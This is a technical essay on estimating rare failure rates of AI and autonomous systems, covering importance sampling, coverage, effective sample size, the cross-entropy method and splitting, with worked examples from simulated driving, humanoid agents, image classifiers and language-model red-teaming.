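Suppose that all of a model's failures come from two kinds of input. Region A has probability 1 in 10,000, and the model fails on it 1% of the time. Region B has probability 1 in a million, and the model fails on it half the time. The true failure rate is

$$10^{-4}\times 0.01 + 10^{-6}\times 0.5 = 1.5\times 10^{-6}.$$

A direct sample of 1,000 inputs has only about a 10% chance of containing anything from either region. An evaluator who knows about both can instead draw 500 inputs from each, picking inputs within a region in the same proportions as real users send them. The proposal gives each region a probability of one half, so the weights are $10^{-4}/0.5 = 2\times10^{-4}$ for A and $10^{-6}/0.5 = 2\times10^{-6}$ for B. The evaluator should see about 5 failures from A and 250 from B. That is a failure rate of 25.5% in the sample, but the weights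 correct it:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{5\times 2\times10^{-4} + 250\times 2\times10^{-6}}{1{,}000} = 1.5\times10^{-6}.$$

The standard error is about $0.45\times10^{-6}$, or 30% of the rate. Direct sampling would need about 7.5 million rollouts to do as well.

Nearly all of this error comes from region A, which supplies only 2% of the failures in the sample but two thirds of the true rate. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance in a way that makes this clear. If a share $r$ of the proposal's draws fail, then

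$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{P}) = \frac{P^2}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

The first term is the noise from having too few failures. In the second term, $\chi^2$ is the chi-square divergence, which measures how far the mixture of failures under $q$ differs from the mixture in real use. It is zero when the two match. In the example, the first term is 2.9 and the second is 85, so an evaluator would gain almost nothing by making the search find even more failures in B.

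Moving draws from B to A helps. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) shows that when a case fails only some of the time, the best proposal is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. Here that means 934 draws from A and 66 from B. The evaluator would then see about 42 failures instead of 255, but the standard error would drop to $0.33\times10^{-6}$. The evaluator would need a small pilot run to estimate $f$ for each region before choosing the split.

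### Coverage

Suppose the search finds only region B, which is quite likely because inputs in B fail fifty times as often as those in A. The evaluator draws all 1,000 inputs from B. Each has a weight of $10^{-6}$ and about 500 fail, so the estimate is $5\times10^{-7}$, with a standard error of $0.016\times10^{-6}$. This estimate misses two thirds of the risk and is 63 standard errors below the true rate, even though it looks far more precise than the earlier result.

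Coverage is the share of the true failure probability that lies in cases the proposal reaches in a sample of practical size. In this example it is one third. The standard error describes only how well the evaluator has measured the failures in B.

Giving A a small probability makes $q$ positive wherever the model fails, so the estimator becomes unbiased, but most evaluations still underestimate the failure rate. Suppose the proposal draws from A once in every thousand cases and from B otherwise. A sample of 1,000 will contain about one input from A, and that input has only a 1% chance of failing. About 99% of evaluations therefore contain no failure from A and give an estimate of roughly 0.5 per million. In the remaining 1%, a single failure from A, with a weight of 0.1, raises the estimate to about 100 per million. The average over all evaluations is 1.5 per million, which is the true rate.

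A developer runs only one such evaluation, though, and it will almost certainly give an answer three times too low. An unbiased estimator with poor coverage is usually too low because a few enormous overestimates balance many underestimates. Yang and colleagues found the same problem with language models, using a modified copy of a model as the proposal. When they trained the copy too strongly towards the failure, it produced a narrow set of outputs and the estimates were severely too low.

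Samples from the proposal can't show how well it covers real failures, so checking its coverage requires other evidence. Real incidents are particularly useful. In the example, two thirds of real failures come from A, the region the proposal misses, so there is a 99.6% chance that at least one of five independent incidents would come from A. Failures found by a different search method can also help, but both searches may miss the same failures.

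### Effective sample size

Evaluators often check an importance-sampling estimate by calculating its effective sample size,

$$n_e = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Elvira (2018) explains that the effective sample size comes from comparing the variance of importance sampling with that of plain sampling. It equals the number of draws when all the weights are the same and is close to 1 when one weight dominates. For a failure rate, the sums used to compute it are best restricted to the failures. The estimated relative standard error is then $\sqrt{1/n_e - 1/n}$, where $n_e$ is the effective sample size of the failures and $n$ is the total number of draws.

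A low effective sample size is a useful warning. Owen gives the example of a software project with ten tasks, each of random length, and estimates the probability that it takes more than 70 days. He first made every task four times as long on average. The effective sample size from 10,000 draws was only 4.9, and one draw had 43% of the total weight. He then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 draws, the effective sample size was 7,470, and the estimate was 3.2 in 100,000 with a relative error of about 1%. Lengthening the other six tasks had distorted the weights without making an overrun much more likely.

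A high value means much less. Here are the three ways of dividing 1,000 draws between regions A and B, with rates per million:

| Draws from A and B | Expected failures | Expected estimate | Standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 255 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 11 |
| 934 and 66 | 42 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 20 |
| 0 and 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.016 | 500 |

The worst design has by far the highest effective sample size. The formula uses only the weights in the sample, and in the last row those are all equal because every draw comes from B. Failures from A would have large weights, but the sample contains none. Yang and colleagues also point out that, for language models, the effective sample size can be high even when the divergence is arbitrarily large, if some kinds of failure never appear.

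Other checks based on the sample have similar problems. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will probably fall below it, whatever the problem. A small estimated variance can't be a valid test of whether the sample is large enough, because some problems need far more samples than others. The sample size in their proof is astronomically large, but they also give a simple coin-tossing example in which the estimated error is misleadingly small with up to a million draws.

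They suggest accepting the estimate if the largest weight's share of the total is below about 1% on average. This worked well in their coin-tossing example, but they also give a counterexample that closely resembles the two-region problem. For the failures here, the test would reject the sound 500–500 design, where one failure from A has 13% of the total weight, and accept the design that misses A, where the largest share is 0.2%.

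### Mixture proposals

Hesterberg's defensive mixture guards against very large weights by drawing some cases from the original distribution. With a share $\alpha$ of draws from $p$ and the rest from a proposal $q_0$, the combined proposal is

$$q(x) = \alpha\,p(x) + (1-\alpha)\,q_0(x).$$

Because $q(x)$ is at least $\alpha\,p(x)$, no weight can exceed $1/\alpha$. The estimate is therefore roughly no worse than one from direct sampling with $\alpha n$ draws, however badly the evaluator chose $q_0$. Hesterberg generally sets $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.5.

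Taking some draws from the original distribution as a safeguard adds little error. Hesterberg estimated the 1% probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.326, using 40 draws per estimate. Direct sampling had a mean squared error of 2.475 squared percentage points. Drawing instead from a normal distribution centred on 2.326 cut this to 0.068, and taking 10% of the draws from the original distribution raised it only to 0.075.

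But the protection is weak when failures are very rare, because a defensive mixture only stops importance sampling from being much worse than direct sampling, which is itself useless at such low rates with few draws. Suppose the evaluator who knows only about B takes 100 of the 1,000 draws from $p$. The chance that these include a failure from A is 1 in 10,000, so the estimate will almost always miss A and be about a third of the true rate. If they do include one, it would get the maximum weight of 10 and raise the estimate to about 1%, when the true rate is 1.5 in a million.

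A mixture can do more if it has a separate component for each known way of failing. Owen cites work on electrical grids that used this approach for about 5,000 kinds of failure. When a case could have come from several components, the evaluator should divide $p(x)$ by the density of the whole mixture, not by the density of the component that produced the case. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, note that this provably lowers the variance but takes more computation, because the evaluator has to calculate every component's density for every case.

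A broad component will probably find more undiscovered failures than $p$ itself. Suppose region A makes up a tenth of a wider class of suspicious inputs, and that class has probability 1 in 1,000. Then 5,000 draws from the class would produce about five failures from A, even if the evaluator did not know that A existed.

### Self-normalised weights

Sometimes an evaluator can calculate $p$ and $q$ only up to an unknown constant. One can say that one case is three times as likely as another, for example, but not how likely either is. Self-normalised importance sampling deals with this by dividing by the sum of the weights:

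$$\tilde{P} = \frac{\sum_i w_i C_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Any constant factor appears in both sums and cancels. However, the rollouts that didn't fail now affect the estimate, because their weights are in the denominator. The proposal therefore has to cover everything that $p$ covers, including the ordinary inputs on which the model behaves well.

The 500–500 design does not meet this requirement. The weights on its failures add up to 0.0015 and all its weights add up to 0.101, so the self-normalised estimate is 1.5%, about ten thousand times too high. The sample contains only inputs from A and B, so the estimate is the failure rate among those inputs.

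Even with full coverage, self-normalising is usually a poor choice for small probabilities. Owen points out that the best proposal for this estimator takes half its draws from cases that don't fail, so the variance can't approach zero as it can with ordinary weights. In Hesterberg's test with the normal distribution, self-normalising raised the mean squared error from 0.068 to 4.14, which is worse than direct sampling. With a mixture that took half its draws from $p$, the errors were much closer, at 0.13 for ordinary weights and 0.16 for self-normalised ones. Hesterberg recommends ordinary weights for small probabilities. An evaluator who has to normalise should take a large share of the draws from $p$.

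### The cross-entropy method

So far the evaluator has chosen the proposal by hand. The cross-entropy method fits it automatically, by making it as close as possible to the ideal proposal $q^*$. It measures closeness by the KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q^*\,\|\,q) = \sum_x q^*(x)\,\ln\frac{q^*(x)}{q(x)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. Its unit is the nat, because it uses natural logarithms. We can't calculate $q^*$, but we can estimate the best fit from failures already found. For a family of proposals $q_\theta$, such as normal distributions with different means, the update is

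$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_\theta \sum_i w(x_i)\,C_i \ln q_\theta(x_i).$$

This is ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting to the failures, with each failure counted according to its importance weight.

At the start there may be no failures to fit. The method gets round this with a score that shows how close each case came to failing, and a threshold that moves towards the real one. Each round has four steps:

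1. Draw a batch of cases from the current proposal and calculate their weights.
2. Sort the cases by score.
3. Set a temporary threshold that the top 10%, say, exceed, or use the real failure threshold if the top 10% already exceed it.
4. Refit the proposal to the cases above the threshold, using their weights.

Suppose a controller fails when a sensor error exceeds 5 standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this happens about once in 3.5 million uses. We use normal proposals with a standard deviation of 1 and adjust only the mean, starting from 0. In the first round, the top 10% of errors are above 1.28, and their average, 1.76, becomes the new mean. The next two rounds, with thresholds of 3.04 and 4.60, move the mean to 3.32 and then 4.80. More than 10% of draws now exceed 5, so the fourth round uses 5 as its threshold and gives a mean of 5.19. About 57% of draws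 from this final proposal are failures. A sample of 1,000 draws from it estimates the failure rate with a relative standard error of 7.5%. Direct sampling would need about 600 million rollouts to be as precise.

This works well because there is only one way to fail. Owen tries the method on two independent normal variables, counting a failure when either exceeds 6. The proposal shifts towards large values of one variable and rarely samples large values of the other, so the estimate is about half what it should be. Refitting can make the problem worse, because each new batch contains more of the same kind of failure as the last. Corso and colleagues address this by fitting several proposals and combining them in a mixture.

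The method also needs a score that rises before a failure occurs. In a driving simulator, an obvious score is based on the distance to the nearest car. But Yang and colleagues point out that there may be no natural way to measure how close an agent came to a failure such as deleting important data, and learning a measure from ordinary rollouts would require examples of the rare failure.

### Why long outputs need so many samples

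The KL divergence also determines roughly how many samples importance sampling needs. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that estimating the probability of a rare event takes about

$$n \approx e^{\mathrm{KL}(q^*\|q)}$$

draws, if the logarithms of the weights vary little compared with the divergence itself. With far fewer draws, the estimate is usually too low. Direct sampling is a special case of the rule. If $q = p$, the divergence is $\ln(1/P)$, so the rule gives $1/P$ draws, which is the number needed to expect one failure.

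Without the condition on the weights, the rule can suggest far too few draws. In the example where the proposal draws from A once in a thousand cases, the divergence is about 7.3 nats, so the rule suggests 1,400 draws, but a failure from A turns up only once in every 100,000 draws. The divergence is an average, and the failures from B, which the proposal covers very well, pull it down. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition that avoids this problem. The number of draws has to be large compared with $q^*(x)/q(x)$ for nearly all failures, counted by how often they occur in real use. For failures from A, that ratio is about 67,000. The paper also proves that a large expected number of failures in the sample is necessary for an accurate estimate but not sufficient.

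Rarity alone doesn't make the required sample large. For a normal variable exceeding a high threshold, Beh and colleagues show that the divergence of the best normal proposal levels off at about 0.42 nats as the threshold rises, so the number of draws needed hardly grows. But they warn that this proposal's weights occasionally become extremely large, and they suspect that direct sampling may converge faster once the sample is big enough for both methods to work.

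Length is a bigger problem. The importance weight of a language model's whole output is a product with one factor for each token:

$$w(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{q(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}.$$

The KL divergence of the whole output is the sum of the divergences at each token, so small mismatches add up over long outputs. Suppose the proposal differs from the failure distribution by 0.1 nats per token, which means it gives each token of a typical failure about 10% too little probability. Over 100 tokens the divergence is 10 nats, so the rule requires $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 samples. Over 200 tokens it requires about 485 million, and over 400 tokens $e^{40}$, or about $2\times10^{17}$.

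Even these figures are optimistic. If the logarithms of the weights are roughly normal, their standard deviation at 100 tokens is about 4.5 nats, so half of the failure probability lies in outputs that a sample of 22,000 would probably miss. Adding one standard deviation to the exponent raises the required sample size to about 2 million.

Importance sampling with a poor proposal can also need more samples than direct sampling. Direct sampling of a one-in-a-million failure needs about a million rollouts, whatever the length of the output. If the proposal diverges from the original model by 0.1 nats per token, importance sampling needs more than a million once the output passes 138 tokens, because $\ln(10^6)$ is about 13.8 nats. For longer outputs, the evaluator would do better to sample from the original model and count failures.

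But a modest improvement in the proposal greatly reduces the number of samples needed. At 0.01 nats per token, a 400-token output has a divergence of only 4 nats, and the rule gives 55 draws. Owen's software project suggests that, to get closer to that, a proposal should change the probabilities of only the few tokens that decide whether the output fails and leave the rest as in the original model.

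## Simulated agents and image classifiers, whose inputs have a known density

To reweight failures, an evaluator has to know how probable each one was in real use. This is fairly easy in a simulator, because the evaluator wrote the program that places the cars or shapes the road and can calculate the probability of any situation it produces. The same is true when the evaluator tests an image classifier on random changes to a picture. Most of the results below date from 2018 to 2023, and several methods that researchers now use on language models come from this work.

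### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

Uesato and colleagues tested two kinds of simulated agent. One drives a car round a track and fails if it hits a wall, and the other controls a humanoid body and fails if it falls over. The input is the shape of the track or the starting pose. The tester can draw millions of these with almost no computation, but running the agent takes much more. After training for fewer than 300,000 runs, a typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 runs. Even an evaluation as long as the training would have about a 7% chance of recording no falls.

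The solution was a failure predictor, a neural network that estimates the chance of failure from the starting condition. The final agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples to train this network, so Uesato and colleagues trained it on records of earlier versions of the same agent, which failed much more often. The network also received the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions, so it could make predictions for the finished agent. The records already existed, so this took no extra runs.

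To search for a failure, the evaluator draws 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeats this until the agent fails. To estimate the failure rate, the evaluator uses the predictor to build a proposal distribution:

1. Draw a starting condition from the original distribution and calculate its predicted failure probability, $\hat f$.
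2. Keep it with probability $\sqrt{\hat f}$. Otherwise discard it without running the agent.
3. Run the agent on the conditions that remain.
4. Give each failure the weight $Z/\sqrt{\hat f}$, where $Z$ is the average of $\sqrt{\hat f}$ over a large number of fresh draws, and divide the total by the number of runs.

The evaluator needs only a readily available supply of inputs from the original distribution, not a formula for its density $p(x)$, because the proposal is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{\hat f(x)}$ and $p(x)$ cancels from the weight. For the humanoid, this supply was about 60 million poses recorded from another agent.

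The table gives the number of runs each task required. The search figures are medians over five agents, and "estimate the rate" means getting within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% probability.

| Task | Direct sampling | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving: find one failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Driving: estimate the rate | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid: find one failure | 110,000 | 33 |
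| Humanoid: estimate the rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The predictor cut the number of runs needed to find a failure by a factor of 198 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid, but it cut the number needed to estimate the failure rate by factors of only about 14 and 34. Estimation takes more runs because a search can stop at any failure, while an estimate has to cover every important kind. The evaluator therefore also has to test conditions that look less dangerous.

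The efficiency of predictor-based estimates also helps a developer choose between versions of an agent. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent from different points in its training. With direct sampling, 36 of them never failed, so the evaluator could not rank those 36. The version chosen using predictor-based estimates was at least three times as reliable as the one chosen by direct sampling.

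### When weaker agents mislead

The predictor only has to distinguish more dangerous starting conditions from less dangerous ones, not estimate how often the final agent fails. If every prediction is ten times too high, the error cancels between $\sqrt{\hat f}$ and $Z$, and the estimate stays the same. The predictor can therefore be trained on weaker agents, which produce many more failures, as long as the same conditions are difficult for the final agent.

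Suppose one starting pose in 1,000 leans heavily, and early versions of the agent often fell from these poses. The predictor gives leaning poses a score of 0.25 and every other pose 0.0001. The evaluator keeps half of the leaning poses and 1% of the rest, which raises the share of leaning poses from 0.1% to 4.8% of runs. The final agent falls from 1% of leaning poses. It also falls from 1% of poses with crossed feet, which are just as common but which the early versions handled well. The true failure rate is 2 in 100,000, half from each kind of pose.

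In 15,000 runs, the evaluator should see on average about seven falls from leaning poses and 0.14 from poses with crossed feet. About 87% of evaluations will contain no crossed-feet falls and give an estimate of about half the true rate. For this new kind of failure, the predictor is no better than direct sampling. Such a failure is plausible, because Uesato and colleagues found that reliability did not improve steadily during training and that the last version was not the safest.

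Uesato and colleagues argue that their estimates covered the failures well, because missing an important kind would have made the variance extremely large. That variance may not show up in a single sample, as the two-region example showed. But they also measured the true failure rates by direct sampling, with 5 million runs for driving and 20 million for the humanoid, and the predictor-based estimates converged on those rates. This is much better evidence, though an evaluator of a new system would not normally have it. Uesato and colleagues suggest running direct sampling alongside and using its result if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the computation, but it doesn't help when failures are too rare for direct sampling to find.

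### Crash rates in simulated traffic

Driving tests usually involve other road users, so the tester needs a probability distribution over what they do. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues learned one from US government recordings of highway traffic. They trained neural networks to imitate the recorded drivers, then fitted a normal distribution to 404 of the networks' parameters. Each draw from this distribution gives a slightly different driving style. Five cars driven by these networks shared a simulated 2 km stretch of a California highway with the automated car, and other distributions set each car's starting position, angle and speed.

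The severity score was the shortest time to collision during the run, where time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if they kept moving as they were. A run counted as dangerous if its score fell below a threshold. O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to shift the distributions towards dangerous traffic, then reweighted the results. Under the fitted proposal distribution, other vehicles boxed in the automated car, and those behind it drove about 20% faster.

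For a car that steers by lidar (laser range-finding), they compared three estimates of the rate of dangerous events, here per million runs with standard errors:

| Threshold | Direct, 1.3 million runs | Reweighted, 100,000 runs | Direct, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 seconds | 12 ± 3 | 20 ± 9 | 20 ± 14 |
| 0.15 seconds | 81 ± 8 | 66 ± 15 | 100 ± 32 |
| 0.19 seconds | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
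| 0.20 seconds | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

O'Kelly and colleagues report a speed-up of 2 to 20 times over direct sampling, based on the number of dangerous events in samples of equal size. The gain in precision was smaller in this test. At the lowest threshold, reweighting reduced the variance by a factor of about 2.5, but fitting the proposal took another 500,000 runs, in 100 rounds of 5,000. Using all 600,000 runs for direct sampling would have given a standard error of about 4.5 per million, half the standard error with reweighting.

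Reweighting did better with a car that steers by camera, where each simulation takes about 15 times as long. O'Kelly and colleagues used only 20,000 runs for fitting and 50,000 for the estimate. At the lowest threshold, the standard error was 18 per million, compared with 46 for direct sampling with 50,000 runs. If these standard errors are right, reweighting needs less than a quarter as many runs as direct sampling to reach the same standard error, even counting the runs used for fitting.

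The reweighted estimates may be too small. Across the two cars, seven of the eight are below the best direct estimate, two of them by about 2.5 standard errors. The thresholds overlap, so the comparisons are not independent, and chance could explain some of the gaps. But a proposal that misses some kinds of dangerous traffic would also produce this pattern.

Corso and colleagues show this error in a much simpler system, a controller that balances a pole while random forces push it. The pole can fall left or right, and with continuous forces it falls in about 2 of every 100,000 runs. Estimates from 50,000 direct samples were wrong by about 100% on average. Corso and colleagues then trained a neural network to choose the forces. With one proposal, the network usually produced falls in only one direction. In ten repetitions, its estimates averaged 51% too low with a standard deviation of only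 2 percentage points, so an evaluator could easily have mistaken their consistency for accuracy. When the network used two proposals, each proposal specialised in one direction, and the average error fell to 10%. The researchers' methods failed in early tests with many forces to choose at each step, so it is unclear how far the result extends to realistic traffic.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest saving. In its simulator, the surrounding cars normally behave like recorded human drivers. A neural network selects the moments when one of them may make a dangerous move and sets the probability of that move. At all other moments the proposal matches the original distribution, so they contribute a factor of 1 to the importance weight. This largely avoids the enormous weights that long rollouts can produce.

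Feng and colleagues also removed uneventful moments from the network's training data, because they make up almost all driving and give the network little to learn from. In a simpler task, where a network only had to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3% of time steps. A network trained on all the data made no progress.

The basic test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. The automated car crashed in 0.158 of every million drives in ordinary traffic and in 3,210 per million in the modified traffic, about 20,000 times as often. To reach a chosen precision, direct sampling needed 190 million drives, about 2,100 times as many as the 91,000 the reweighted test needed on average. This reduction in drives is smaller than the increase in crash rate because the crashes in the modified traffic have unequal weights, so the reweighted test needed about 290 crashes to reach that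 precision, while direct sampling needed about 30.

When Feng and colleagues collected training data with the same network they were training, the crash rate in the modified traffic rose substantially, but the reweighted estimate came out too low. They fixed this by collecting the data with a separately designed policy (a rule for choosing the cars' moves) that stayed the same throughout training. The estimate then matched the one from direct sampling. They could detect the underestimate only because they had also run more than 200 million ordinary drives for comparison.

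### The answer depends on the traffic model

Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that it agrees on average with direct sampling in the same simulated traffic. That traffic may differ from traffic on real roads. If almost all crashes happen when another driver cuts in sharply, and the traffic model makes these cut-ins ten times too rare, both direct sampling and reweighting will give a crash rate nearly ten times too low.

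An evaluator can check part of a traffic model against accident records. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, simulated drivers at one roundabout crashed 1.25 times per 10,000 km, and the real rate was 1.21. The simulation also reproduced the mix of crash types and severities in police reports from 2016 to 2020. This is good evidence that the model captures how people crash into each other at that roundabout, but weaker evidence about an automated car, because people may drive differently near one. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that their highway recordings contain no information about whether they do.

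Feng and colleagues also drove a real automated car on test tracks while a computer supplied virtual traffic around it. This method doesn't require a perfect simulation of the car's sensors and mechanics, but the other drivers' behavior still comes from a model.

*Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) selects test cases from the largest study of everyday driving, aiming for a set that both resembles real traffic and covers high-risk situations. Using real cases avoids some of the errors of an invented traffic model, but drivers in a recording can't react to what the tested car does. If the selection contains more high-risk cases than real traffic does, the evaluator still has to correct for the difference before reporting a failure rate.

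### Splitting

Splitting estimates a small probability without importance weights. It multiplies several larger probabilities, each of which an evaluator can measure with a modest sample. The idea goes back to a 1951 paper by Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris on particles passing through a barrier. The version below is also called subset simulation or adaptive multilevel splitting.

The method needs a severity score $s(x)$ that reaches some limit $L$ when the system fails. With increasing thresholds $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = L$, the failure rate is

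$$P = \Pr(s \ge L_1)\times\Pr(s \ge L_2 \mid s \ge L_1)\times\cdots\times\Pr(s \ge L_K \mid s \ge L_{K-1}).$$

The evaluator chooses the thresholds during the test:

1. Draw $N$ cases from the input distribution, run the system on each, and record the scores.
2. Set a threshold that the most severe tenth of cases reach. If at least a tenth have already failed, record the fraction that failed and go to step 5.
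3. Keep the cases above the threshold and generate new ones from them until there are $N$ again, using a Markov chain that never goes below the threshold.
4. Return to step 2 with the new set.
5. Multiply the fractions from all the rounds.

A Markov chain is a sequence in which each case depends only on the one before it. To take a step, the evaluator makes a small random change to the current case $x$ and runs the system on the result, $x'$. If the score is below the threshold, the chain stays at $x$. Otherwise it moves to $x'$ with probability $\min(1, p(x')/p(x))$, assuming that a change from $x$ to $x'$ is as likely as the reverse. This rule, called Metropolis–Hastings, keeps cases above the threshold in the same proportions as in real use. Because the rule uses only the ratio $p(x')/p(x)$, the density needs to be known only up to a constant factor.

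Suppose $N$ is 1,000. The evaluator keeps the 100 most severe cases and generates 900 new ones, and does this five times. In the final set, 30% of the cases are failures. The estimated failure rate is

$$0.1^5 \times 0.3 = 3\times10^{-6}.$$

This takes $1{,}000 + 5\times 900 = 5{,}500$ runs. Direct sampling would need about 3.3 million runs to find ten failures. If all the cases at each level were independent, the relative standard error of the splitting estimate would be about 22%, compared with 32% for direct sampling with ten failures.

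However, a new case made by one small change is very similar to the original, so the real error is larger. Taking more steps before recording each new case makes the cases less alike, but every step requires another run. Ten steps per case would raise the total to 46,000 runs, still far fewer than direct sampling needed to find ten failures. With 1,000 steps, the total would be about 4.5 million, which is more than direct sampling needed.

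### Splitting with image classifiers

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) applied splitting to neural networks that classify images in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. They took a picture that the network labelled correctly, changed every pixel by a random amount up to a limit, and estimated how often such a change makes the network choose the wrong label. To score how close each changed picture came to being mislabelled, they subtracted the network's score for the correct label from its highest score for any other label. The difference is negative while the network's answer is right and reaches zero at the point of failure.

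The first test of the method used a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide, for which other researchers had written 500 safety properties. Exact mathematical checks had shown that the network could violate 172 of them but not the other 328. Splitting classified all 500 correctly. Direct sampling with 10 billion inputs per property missed eight of the rarest violations. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for direct sampling.

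Webb and colleagues used 10,000 cases per level and 1,000 chain steps per case, so each new level needed up to 10 million evaluations of the network. At these settings, splitting takes about 50 million evaluations to estimate a failure rate of one in a million. Direct sampling would find about 50 failures with that many evaluations, so splitting has little advantage. For a rate of one in a trillion, splitting needs about 110 million evaluations, while direct sampling would need 10 trillion to find ten failures. Splitting suits extremely rare failures of systems that take little compute to run.

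On pictures of handwritten digits and small colour photographs, splitting's estimates closely matched direct sampling wherever failures were common enough to count. The photographs have about four times as many input values as the digits and needed more chain steps for similar accuracy. Splitting also agreed with direct sampling on a larger network with about 2 million parameters, and took 5 to 15 minutes where direct sampling took about an hour.

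The failure rate can also reveal changes that a yes-or-no check would miss. Webb and colleagues measured the failure rate of a digit classifier as it trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rate also fell under changes of up to 0.2, but under changes of up to 0.3 it started to rise again after about 20 passes through the training data.

If a system can't fail, the thresholds approach the limit but never reach it, and the algorithm runs forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running product falls below a chosen minimum and report a rate of zero. This zero doesn't come with a confidence bound like the one the rule of three gives, because it depends on the chains having explored the inputs properly. Webb and colleagues also warn that the failure rate may be the wrong measure when an adversary chooses the inputs. An attacker needs only one picture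 close to the original that the classifier gets wrong, however rarely random changes would produce it.

### What splitting needs

Like the cross-entropy method, splitting needs a score that rises before a failure occurs. If the evaluator records only whether the system failed, all the successful cases have the same score, and splitting cannot pick out the most severe tenth to keep. Uesato and colleagues used weaker agents instead of either method for this reason. A graded score can also be misleading. For example, a score that measures only the distance to the car in front gives no warning of a collision from the side, so the early rounds may discard the cases that would have led to one.

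The evaluator also needs a way to move between nearby inputs. This is simple for pixels, positions and speeds, where a small change usually has a small effect, but harder for text, where changing one word can reverse the meaning of a prompt. If the simulator uses random numbers, the evaluator should treat them as part of the input. Otherwise the same case could score above the threshold on one run and below it on the next.

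Finally, the chains must not get stuck in one failure region. Suppose most failures come from region B, but only 1 in 1,000 of the cases above an early threshold lead towards it. A set of 1,000 independent cases has a 37% chance of containing none of these. If it contains none and the chains can't cross into B from elsewhere, the run will never reach B, and the estimate will be far too low.

Increasing the number of chain steps until the estimate stops changing, as Webb and colleagues did, can reveal chains that move too slowly. Repeating the whole procedure with fresh starting cases is a better test for a missing region, because some repetitions may find B and give much higher estimates. But if B is rare enough at the early thresholds, all the repetitions may miss it and give the same wrong estimate.

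## Why the probability of a prompt is hard to compute

Unlike simulated traffic, user prompts come from people, and no formula gives the probability that a person will type a particular sentence. When a red team finds a prompt that causes a failure, it usually knows neither term of the importance weight $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability that a user sends the prompt and $q(x)$ is the probability that the red team generates it.

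### Both halves of the weight are missing

The top half, $p(x)$, is the probability that a user sends the prompt. A developer with logs can sample prompts from roughly this distribution, but that doesn't reveal the probability of any particular prompt. One way to estimate it is to use the prompt's frequency in the logs. A jailbreak that appears 500 times among 10 million logged prompts has a probability of about 5 in 100,000. But most long prompts appear once or never, and a new attack has a frequency of zero whether its true probability is $10^{-8}$ or $10^{-40}$.

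We can still estimate the total probability of all unseen prompts from the log. The Good–Turing estimate, published in 1953, puts the chance that the next prompt is new at about the share of logged prompts that occur exactly once. If 6 million of the 10 million logged prompts occur once, the next prompt has about a 60% chance of being new. But the estimate doesn't give the probability of any particular unseen prompt.

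The denominator, $q(x)$, is the probability that the search produces the prompt. The evaluator can't compute it for a human red-teamer. If a language model writes the attack in one pass, $q(x)$ is the product of the model's token probabilities. But many automated attackers revise their prompts based on the target's responses, and the probability of the final prompt is then a sum over every series of drafts that could have led to it. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance-sampling method as long as the evaluator can compute the ratios, but this condition almost always fails for real prompts.

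### One request, many texts

Even a perfect formula for $p(x)$ would give the probability of only one text, but people usually care about a request that users can word in many ways. Suppose a harmful request has 20 words, with three interchangeable choices for each, so there are $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, wordings. If users make the request once in a million prompts and use all the wordings equally, each has a probability of about $3\times10^{-16}$. A red team that finds 50 working wordings and adds up their exact probabilities gets about $10^{-14}$, although the request could be contributing $10^{-6}$ to the failure rate. To capture that contribution, the proposal distribution has to produce the whole range of wordings.

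Tokenisation adds a smaller complication. A language model gives probabilities to sequences of tokens, and the same text can be split into tokens in many ways, so the probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all its tokenisations. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* that the paper's abstract has more than $10^{267}$ tokenisations under the vocabulary of the language model Llama 2. They prove that computing the sum is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, which nobody knows how to do efficiently.

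In practice, evaluators use only the canonical tokenisation, which the model's tokeniser produces. Geh and colleagues found that this tokenisation usually has nearly all the probability, but there are exceptions. For the word "Hypnopaturist", the canonical tokenisation has 0.04% of the probability and another has 99.48%, so using only the canonical one would underestimate the word's probability by a factor of 2,500.

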